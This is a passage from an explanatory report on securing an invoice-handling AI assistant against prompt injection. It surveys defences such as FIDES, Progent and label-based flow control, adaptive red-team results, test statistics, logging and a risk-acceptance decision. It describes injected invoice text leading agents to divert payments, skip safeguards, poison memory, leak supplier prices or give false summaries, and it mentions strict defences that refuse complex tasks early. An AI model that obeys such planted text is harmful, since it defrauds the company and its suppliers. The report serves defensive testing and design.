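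FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. It hides untrusted data in named variables, as the Dual LLM pattern does, but only when showing the data would lower the label of the model's context. The model can query a quarantined model about a variable, or read the variable directly, which lowers the context's label. Rules can also differ between a tool call's arguments. For example, a rule for sending messages might require a trusted recipient but allow text from an untrusted source.

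Costa and colleagues found no real successful injection against FIDES in AgentDojo when policy checks were on. When nobody was attacking, the drop in completed tasks depended heavily on the workplace.

| Simulated workplace | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel agency | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
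| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The bank is the closest match for an accounts department, and FIDES completed only about half as many tasks there as the ordinary agent. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. The checks blocked these as intended, for the same reason that the rule blocks the £2,000 payment. Some of the other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the names of variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised FIDES's score in the travel agency from 41% to 68%, so the gap between FIDES and the ordinary agent would probably be smaller with a current model.

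Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defended agent because they count a blocked action as a failure, while real products with no label checks would keep stopping to ask the user. When a person can approve a blocked action, labels reduce interruptions because the agent asks only about actions that the rule can't clear. On AgentDojo, basic label checks cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Prudentia, a new agent that takes the rules into account when planning, cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. The reduction would be small for the invoice assistant unless the company also changed the design, since almost every payment depends on an invoice.

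### Letting the honest payment through

Two designs from 2026 offer more precise ways to release the £2,000. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a design that checks authority field by field. Untrusted text can supply a value for a sensitive field only after trusted code has validated the value for that particular field. At the invented company, code could take the order number from the invoice, confirm that the order is open and belongs to this supplier, and then allow the number into the payment's "order" field. The account number would come from the supplier file and the maximum amount from the order. If the invoice said that the finance director had approved an exception, the assistant could quote that sentence in a note but couldn't use it to fill the approval field.

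In 400 test runs with coding agents, Santos-Grueiro observed no case of untrusted text gaining authority it shouldn't have. The agents safely completed their tasks in 231 of the runs (58%).

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) replaces the two labels with the names of everyone whose information influenced an action. The action runs only if the organisation's existing permissions would allow each of them to take it. In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record using a status from Ben's report, and the update goes ahead only if both may edit that record. A supplier has no permission to draft payments at the invented company, so this rule would also block the £2,000 payment. The company could avoid this by giving each supplier a narrow permission to request payment against its own open orders. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about how many ordinary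 tasks their design completes, and their AgentDojo runs included only actions that read data.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks. Filters also looked strong in tests of that kind until adaptive attacks got past them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published a small adaptive test of Progent, using an agent that ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in three of AgentDojo's workplaces.

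| Measure, averaged over three runs | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, which is encouraging after what happened to the filters. But the adaptive attack was less successful than the standard one, so it may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they didn't test attacks that achieve their goal using only permitted tools. For the invoice assistant, those attacks matter most, because fraudulent and honest payments use the same tool.

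The agent also completed far fewer tasks and made about 15 times as many model calls. Shi and colleagues had found little loss of usefulness with GPT-4o. In the later test, the small model both ran the agent and wrote the rules, so poor rules may explain much of the difference. Strict designs have shown similar drawbacks elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tried eight defences and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Those that controlled the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run, or refused complex tasks early.

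### What the evidence covers

The evidence is strongest for unauthorised actions and weakest for false summaries.

| Consequence | Strongest result | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False summary | None; CaMeL, Progent and the type restrictions all leave it out of scope | The clerk relies on a false or slanted answer |
| Skipped safeguard | Santos-Grueiro: no observed escapes in 400 runs, with approval among the protected fields | A safeguard that exists only as a sentence in the prompt |
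| Corrupted or poisoned data | FIDES: no real injection succeeded in AgentDojo, which includes changes to records | A false value in a field that accepts untrusted data; text that acts in a later session |
| Extraction | Cheng and Tsao: 0 of 173 attempts with two agents | Leaks through side effects, such as errors |
| Unauthorised action | FIDES: 152 injections reduced to none; Progent: 39.9% reduced to 1.0% | A wrong amount in a permitted payment |

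The results for extraction also show the value of separate agents. Structured formatting alone let 28.3% of attempts to steal budget figures succeed in Cheng and Tsao's test, while both two-agent designs stopped them all. Labels can help here too, if they record who may read each piece of data. When the assistant combines two sources, only people who may read both can read the result:

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

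Suppose only the company's staff and supplier A may read A's price file, and only the staff and supplier B may read B's. A message that draws on both files can then go only to the staff. This would stop the assistant from sending B's prices to A, even if it had handled both suppliers' invoices in one session.

Shim and colleagues built their defence, FlowSeal, on labels of this kind. Across eight attacks, the agent leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, slightly less than the 75.9% completed with the best prompt-based defence. FlowSeal still uses a language model to check whether outgoing text reveals a protected record, but it doesn't give that model the conversation, where an attacker might try to influence the result.

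To guard against poisoned data, a source label has to stay with the text for as long as it exists. If the assistant saves a line from an invoice to memory and the memory system drops the label, the assistant will treat the line as the company's own note in next month's session.

### Safe actions and false content

None of these designs checks whether a statement is true. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. One email contains an instruction to make the summary empty. The quarantined model follows the instruction, the privileged model sends the empty summary to the right person, and every check passes. A stricter rule could require the message text to be trusted as well, but then the assistant couldn't send a summary of any outside email.

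The zero for FIDES also depends on what counts as a successful injection. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful injections against FIDES with its checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected the successes for all their agents and set aside three kinds: those where the checks had actually blocked the action, those where the rules allowed the action, and those where the attack had changed only the wording of an answer. Attacks that change only the wording are outside their definition of a successful injection, but they are the first line in the invented company's register.

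Whether a false statement costs money depends a lot on what the quarantined model has to report. If the privileged model has it check whether the £2,400 invoice matches the £2,000 order, planted text can produce a false "yes". Every type restriction allows that single-bit answer, and the company overpays by £400. If the quarantined model instead reports the invoice total, ordinary code can compare that total with the order and pay the amount it compared. Planted text can still produce a false total of £2,000, but the code then pays the £2,000 the company agreed to pay, so the attacker gains nothing.

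The company should therefore ask the quarantined model for facts that code can check against the company's records, and leave the judgement to the code. This isn't possible for some tasks, such as telling a clerk whether a supplier's new contract terms are reasonable. No database holds the answer, so a slanted summary can pass through an otherwise secure system.

Combining several independent sources can limit the effect of a dishonest one. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent takes the median of the scores from all of a product's reviews, so one dishonest review has little effect. An attacker who wrote most of the reviews could still control the median, and the method doesn't help with an invoice, which usually has only one author. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid choices, because the agent is permitted to buy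 any of them.

A warning that a summary depends on untrusted text probably wouldn't help, because it would appear on all 10,000 invoices a month.

### Wrong rules and missing labels

Enforcing a rule in code doesn't correct mistakes in the rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. Models also make mistakes when they write them. Most of the attacks that still worked on the ASB benchmark used tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the tools apart without knowing beforehand which ones to trust.

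Rules that are reasonable individually can also be dangerous in combination. The company might let the assistant draft payments to any account in the supplier file, and separately let it correct details in that file. Instructions hidden in an invoice could then cause the assistant to change a supplier's account number and draft a payment to the new account.

Labels need the same care, and a company has many more of them. Costa and colleagues could label AgentDojo's data accurately because they knew which fields its attacks used. Companies have no such list, so they have to decide for each source, and sometimes for each field, whether an outsider could have written the contents. The supplier file is hard to label because staff maintain it but copied many of the names and addresses from suppliers' own letters. Labelling the whole file untrusted would block most payments, while labelling it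 all trusted would mean treating outsiders' text as trusted just because staff typed it in.

A missing label can cause problems whether a system trusts the data or rejects it. Narisetty and colleagues report that FIDES, as released, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it, and nobody will notice the error. Santos-Grueiro's design rejects any field whose source is unknown, which is safer but could hold up payments until someone finds the missing label. A clerk can defeat both designs by pasting a paragraph from a supplier's email into a request, because these systems normally trust whatever the user enters.

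Untrusted labels also spread, because the integrity rule can lower a label but never raise it. If a tenth of the company's internal documents contain something an outsider wrote, and a task draws on ten of them at random, the chance that the result is still trusted is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

The label can be raised again only if a person endorses the data or trusted code validates it. The company would need to decide who may raise it for each kind of data, and revisit the decision whenever the assistant gains a new source. In an accounts department, this might take more work than installing the software.

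## Testing the controls and deciding whether to accept what remains

A rule in code can be wrong and a label can be missing, so the invented company can't tell from the design alone how safe its assistant is. It has to attack its own system and see what gets through. Then somebody with enough authority has to accept the remaining risk or refuse it. The work goes in this order:

1. Write down the unacceptable outcome for each of the five consequences.
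2. Build a test copy of the whole system, with the same permissions as the live one.
3. Have an authorised team attack the copy and adapt to its defences.
4. Measure how much useful work the controls prevent.
5. Decide whether to accept the residual risk, and record who accepted it.
6. Test again after any change of model, prompt or tool.

### Unacceptable outcomes

The company should define failure before anyone runs a test, because people who have seen the results may be tempted to choose a definition the system passes. Each outcome that counts as a failure should be specific enough for two testers to agree on whether it happened.

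| Consequence | Unacceptable outcome | How the testers check |
|---|---|---|
| False summary | The assistant reports a match when the totals differ by more than £50 | Ordinary software compares the totals |
| Skipped safeguard | A new account number takes effect without a phone call to the supplier | The call log |
| Corrupted or poisoned data | Text in an invoice changes a supplier record or a saved note | Copies of both from before and after, then a second session that uses them |
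| Extraction | One supplier's prices reach another supplier | A made-up price in the test files, which the testers look for in every message, link and portal note |
| Unauthorised action | A draft payment has no approved invoice behind it | The payment software's own records |

Tests need a separate success rate for each attacker's goal. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an example in which attacks with five different goals had an average success rate of 57%. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Some attacks succeeded much more often than the average and others much less often, so the average gives little idea of the likely damage.

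### Attacking the whole system

A vendor's test results for a model can't replace a test of the system built around it, because a model can do well in one setting and badly in another, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. The company should test a copy of its system that has the same mailbox, PDF converter, memory and account permissions as the live one, but uses a duplicate supplier file and a payment system that can't move money. Testers should email test invoices to the mailbox instead of pasting text into the model, since the converter may change what the model reads. If the test account has fewer permissions than the real one, the results will look better than they should.

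The team needs written permission that names the systems it may attack, the dates, and a person who can stop the test. It should also know how the defences work. CAISI and the UK's AISI showed why when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. They developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated workplaces, so a criminal may not need to know much about a company to attack it.

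That model is long out of date, but *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer ones. The researchers gave seven web-browsing agents 1,024 tasks each and revised each injection up to 64 times. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. After revision, they succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five.

The success rate also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Against Sonnet 5, the revised attacks succeeded 41% of the time when they only had to change the agent's answer, but 8% when they had to change something in the application. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 81% and 29%. If the invoice assistant behaves similarly, attacks that change its answers are the most likely to work, and a test that checks only for unauthorised payments will miss them.

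Testers also need to measure how much extra work the controls create for clerks. The company could run a month of legitimate invoices through the assistant with and without its controls. Suppose the assistant handles 94% of 10,000 invoices without a clerk's help when the controls are off, and 88% when they are on. Clerks would have 600 more invoices to handle each month, or 50 hours of work at five minutes each. The sample should include plenty of genuine letters about new bank accounts, because these most resemble attacks.

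### What zero successes prove

Suppose the team makes $n$ attempts and none succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the probability of seeing no successes would be $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 0 successes in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or it could be far lower. The team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the bound to 0.1%.

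The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gave an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but if the scenarios were an independent sample, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

Small rates matter because attackers can try again. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

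$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

So the company could see no successful attacks in 300 attempts and still have a more than 50% chance that at least one of the next 100 will succeed.

### Why attempts are not independent

Testers often repeat the same attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many successful attacks may be one attack repeated. Repetition can also inflate the count of failed attacks. If the team's 300 attempts were 30 different attacks, each run ten times with the same result, the company has only 30 independent results, and its upper bound is about 10%, not 1%. The test report should therefore give the number of distinct attacks as well as the number of runs.

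Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent, as happened with Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from the security firm Gray Swan of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. In CAISI's example, making 25 attempts at each goal raised the average success rate only from 57% to 80%.

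*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, by asking it to summarise text that contained an injected tool call. The most effective type of attack succeeded about half the time, and varied attempts were nearly independent of one another. An attacker who sent the same prompt ten times would have succeeded at least once in 93.6% of cases, slightly less often than one who varied it. A much stronger model could behave quite differently.

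The assumption also fails when criminals learn from their failures, since their tenth attempt may be much better than their first. It fails again when they reuse what works. Suppose 1% of attack texts work every time on a particular assistant and the other 99% never do. A criminal who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of succeeding, but if the text works, all 100 attempts succeed. The average success rate is still 1%, but the company would face a small chance of a disaster instead of a 63% chance of an isolated loss.

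The 3/n bound therefore applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. It can show that a test was too small, but it can't predict next year's incidents.

### Reading the published tests

A company that hasn't tested its own system may want to start with published rates. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, is one of the closest to office work. It takes tasks from GDPval, a benchmark based on professional work, and adds attacks modelled on real ones that PromptArmor's researchers found. In one task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker may want to steal data, install ransomware or change a system without permission.

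Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the original 21 models. Individual rates ranged from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. The gap between GPT-6 Astra (7.6%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (10.0%) is too small to choose between them, because each figure has a margin of error of about four points.

The results are marked "k=5", so a buyer should ask, as with the system card for Claude Fable 5, whether a rate such as 10% counts cases or single runs. If it counts single runs, at least one of five independent runs would succeed about 41% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) deals with a similar problem in jailbreak tests. One method had produced a single answer to each prompt, while another had several searches to find a good one. The researchers reran both with a limit of five answers.

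PromptArmor sells AI-risk services, so it benefits when companies worry about these attacks, and it advertises the benchmark's high success rates as a strength. Model developers benefit when companies worry less. These interests can influence which attacks a tester includes and which results it puts first, though they don't in themselves make the numbers wrong.

Cohen and Segal (2026) reported worse results in August in *ENT-IPI Bench*, a study for Alice, another vendor. They tested eight models as business agents on 147 scenarios from seven industries, and every frontier model failed on most of the scenarios. In PromptArmor's test, several frontier models failed on fewer than one case in six. The two tests used different scenarios and sets of models, so the lower failure rates in PromptArmor's test aren't evidence that agents improved between August and November.

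Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, describes an adaptive method based on a study of 14 models, which isolates variables. In general, that means changing one thing, such as the model, while keeping the rest of the test the same. Rates from separate publications almost never differ in only one thing. Opus 5 is a good example, because three tests of the same model gave three different answers:

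| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Gray Swan's general injection test | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| PromptArmor | Office tasks with added attacks, k=5 | 10.0% |

Opus 5 did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra in PromptArmor's test, but it would look far safer to a buyer who compared the first figure for Opus 5 with PromptArmor's 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

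Even a single test can favour some models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan tested Beam, Reflection's model, with an automated attacker called Shade. Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents on Beam, starting each from the point where an outsider could have planted text. But Shade's developers had trained it against Claude models, and a run recorded with one model can lead another to behave unexpectedly. The report therefore advises caution in comparing models.

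Published tests are still useful for ruling out a very weak model and for deciding when to retest. In PromptArmor's results, Kimi K3 failed 31.4% of the time and the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro failed 50.0%, a difference well outside the margins of error. A company that assumed the newer model was safer and upgraded could have made its assistant easier to hijack. The company should specify a fixed model version in its contract where it can, rerun its old attacks before each upgrade, and give the team time to develop new ones.

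### What to log and when to intervene

An invoice assistant processes invoices every day but is tested only a few times a year. David C advises working out in advance how an attacker might corrupt the system, what they would want from it, and what normal operation looks like. Normal operation is fairly easy to describe here. The assistant opens an invoice, looks up an order, compares totals and writes a summary, usually in the same few tool calls.

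| What to log | Details to keep | Possible sign of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Original file, sender, the text that reached the model, versions of the model and prompt | The same odd passage in invoices from unrelated suppliers |
| Tool calls | Every call and its arguments, including calls that a rule blocked | A request for a tool that matching invoices never needs |
| Record changes | Old and new values, source document, approver | A new account number soon after the assistant opened an invoice |
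| Saved notes | The text, the session that wrote it and each later session that read it | A note about how to treat a particular supplier |
| Outputs | Summaries, replies, and the addresses of any links or images | A link to a site the company has never used |

The assistant's account must not be able to edit or delete these logs, and a person or a program must read them.

Clerks who see only the assistant's answers are unlikely to notice an attack. Gray Swan ran a public competition, designed with UK and US government institutes and several AI developers, in which participants tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. Participants made more than 272,000 attempts, and no model was immune. Alerts should therefore depend on what the assistant did, regardless of what it told the clerk.

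A single odd event usually has an innocent explanation, so the first response should be cheap and easy to reverse. Software can hold every draft payment and outgoing message from the session until a clerk looks at it. Two related signs, or one that involves an account number, justify more:

1. Switch off the assistant's tools for changing records, drafting payments and sending messages. It can go on reading invoices if its summaries go to nobody.
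2. Copy the session's input, output and memory before anyone restarts or clears it.
3. Search the mailbox, the retrieval store and saved notes for the same text, and quarantine whatever turns up.
4. Replace any credentials the assistant could have reached, then confirm that the old ones no longer work, which Cline failed to do.
5. Reverse the changes that came from the planted text, and tell the bank and any supplier affected.
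6. Add the attack to the test set, and restore the tools only after the repaired system withstands it and several variations.

The company should rehearse switching off the assistant at least once, preferably on a Friday evening. A clerk who spots a strange payment at six o'clock needs to know who can switch off the assistant, and that person needs to be able to do it from home.

### Should the company keep the assistant?

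All the figures in this decision are invented. The company assumes it will receive 50 malicious invoices a year. The success rates come from its team's tests of 300 distinct attacks for each outcome. The cost of a diverted supplier account, £300,000, is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes every diverted account belongs to one of the largest suppliers. The skipped bank-detail check doesn't get its own line because it is part of the same fraud.

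For each outcome, the expected yearly loss is

$$\text{attempts} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{loss per success}$$

The company compares the present system with one in which the assistant cannot edit supplier records or draft payments. Instead, ordinary software would draft each payment to the account on file once the invoice total, order and delivery record matched.

| Outcome | Loss per success | Success rate now | Yearly loss now | Success rate without payment rights | Yearly loss without payment rights |
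|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted supplier account | £300,000 | 2% | £300,000 | 0% | £0 |
| Unauthorised payment | £25,000 | 4% | £50,000 | 0% | £0 |
| Leaked prices | £20,000 | 3% | £30,000 | 3% | £30,000 |
| False summary | £2,000 | 10% | £10,000 | 20% | £20,000 |
| **Total** | | | **£390,000** | | **£50,000** |

The false-summary rate doubles because the company assumes that criminals who can't reach the payment tools will try harder to fool the clerk. Leaks don't change because payment rights don't affect them.

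A test alone can't establish the two zeros. If the company had only the result of 0 in 300 attempts, the true rate for diverted accounts could still be 1%, and the expected loss could be £150,000 a year. The supplier file's access list is better evidence, because it shows that the assistant's account can't write to the file. The 300 attempts are then needed only to look for a route that nobody thought of, such as a shared folder that the payment software also reads.

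The time the assistant saves clerks is a consideration alongside avoiding losses. The company also considers giving the assistant fixed wording for its replies and removing its other ways of sending information out. It expects these changes to stop the leaks at a cost of £5,000 a year.

Its remaining option is to do without a language model. Suppliers would enter their invoices in a web form with fixed fields, ordinary software would match them to orders, and clerks would type in the PDFs from suppliers who refused to use the form. No software would then treat text in an invoice as instructions. A forged letter could still fool a clerk, as it could under every option.

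| Option | Yearly saving in clerks' time, after running costs | Expected loss per malicious invoice | Net benefit with 50 malicious invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant as it is now | £180,000 | £7,800 | −£210,000 |
| No payment rights | £150,000 | £1,000 | £100,000 |
| No payment rights, fixed replies | £145,000 | £400 | £125,000 |
| No language model | £90,000 | £0 | £90,000 |

The weakest figure is the 50 malicious invoices, because nobody has a sound basis for estimating it. So it's worth working out how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. With $N$ malicious invoices a year, the restricted assistant with fixed replies beats having no language model as long as

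$$145{,}000 - 400N > 90{,}000$$

which holds for up to 137 a year. The assistant as it is now would be the best choice only if the company received fewer than five. The company can therefore be quite unsure about $N$ and still be fairly confident that it should remove the payment rights.

Average losses also don't show how bad a single year could be. With the present permissions and 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one diverted account is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Without payment rights, the largest likely loss from one false summary is £25,000, the most a clerk can approve alone. A company that could survive a £25,000 loss but not a £300,000 one should remove the payment rights even if the average losses were equal.

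The case against using a language model would be stronger if mistakes were irreversible and code couldn't check the model's answers. It would also be stronger if nearly all suppliers already sent structured invoices, since the model would then add little. The company could still use a model for suppliers' letters and disputes, where a structured form wouldn't help.

### Who accepts the residual risk

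Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends so much on the organisation and the use. The company cannot leave the decision to its vendor either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes agent security as a responsibility that developers, deployers, tool providers and users share. The model's developer can make injections less likely to work, but only the company knows how valuable its supplier file is and which permissions it has granted.

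The invented company chooses the restricted assistant with fixed replies, and adds this to the register:

- **Accepted:** false summaries, with an expected loss of up to £20,000 a year and no more than £25,000 in one case.
- **Not accepted:** any route by which text in an invoice can change an account number, start a payment or send out another supplier's prices.
- **Accepted by:** the finance director, by name, with the date.
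- **Evidence:** the access lists, the results for each outcome, the number of distinct attacks, and the share of honest invoices that the assistant still handles.
- **Conditions:** the logs are working, and someone with the authority to switch off the assistant is always on call.
- **Expires:** after six months, or earlier if the model, prompt, tools or sources of documents change, or if the company confirms more than 100 malicious invoices in a year.

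The head of finance systems runs the assistant and is responsible for the cause of the risk, but shouldn't accept the remaining risk. They would be judging their own work, and any loss would come out of the finance director's budget.
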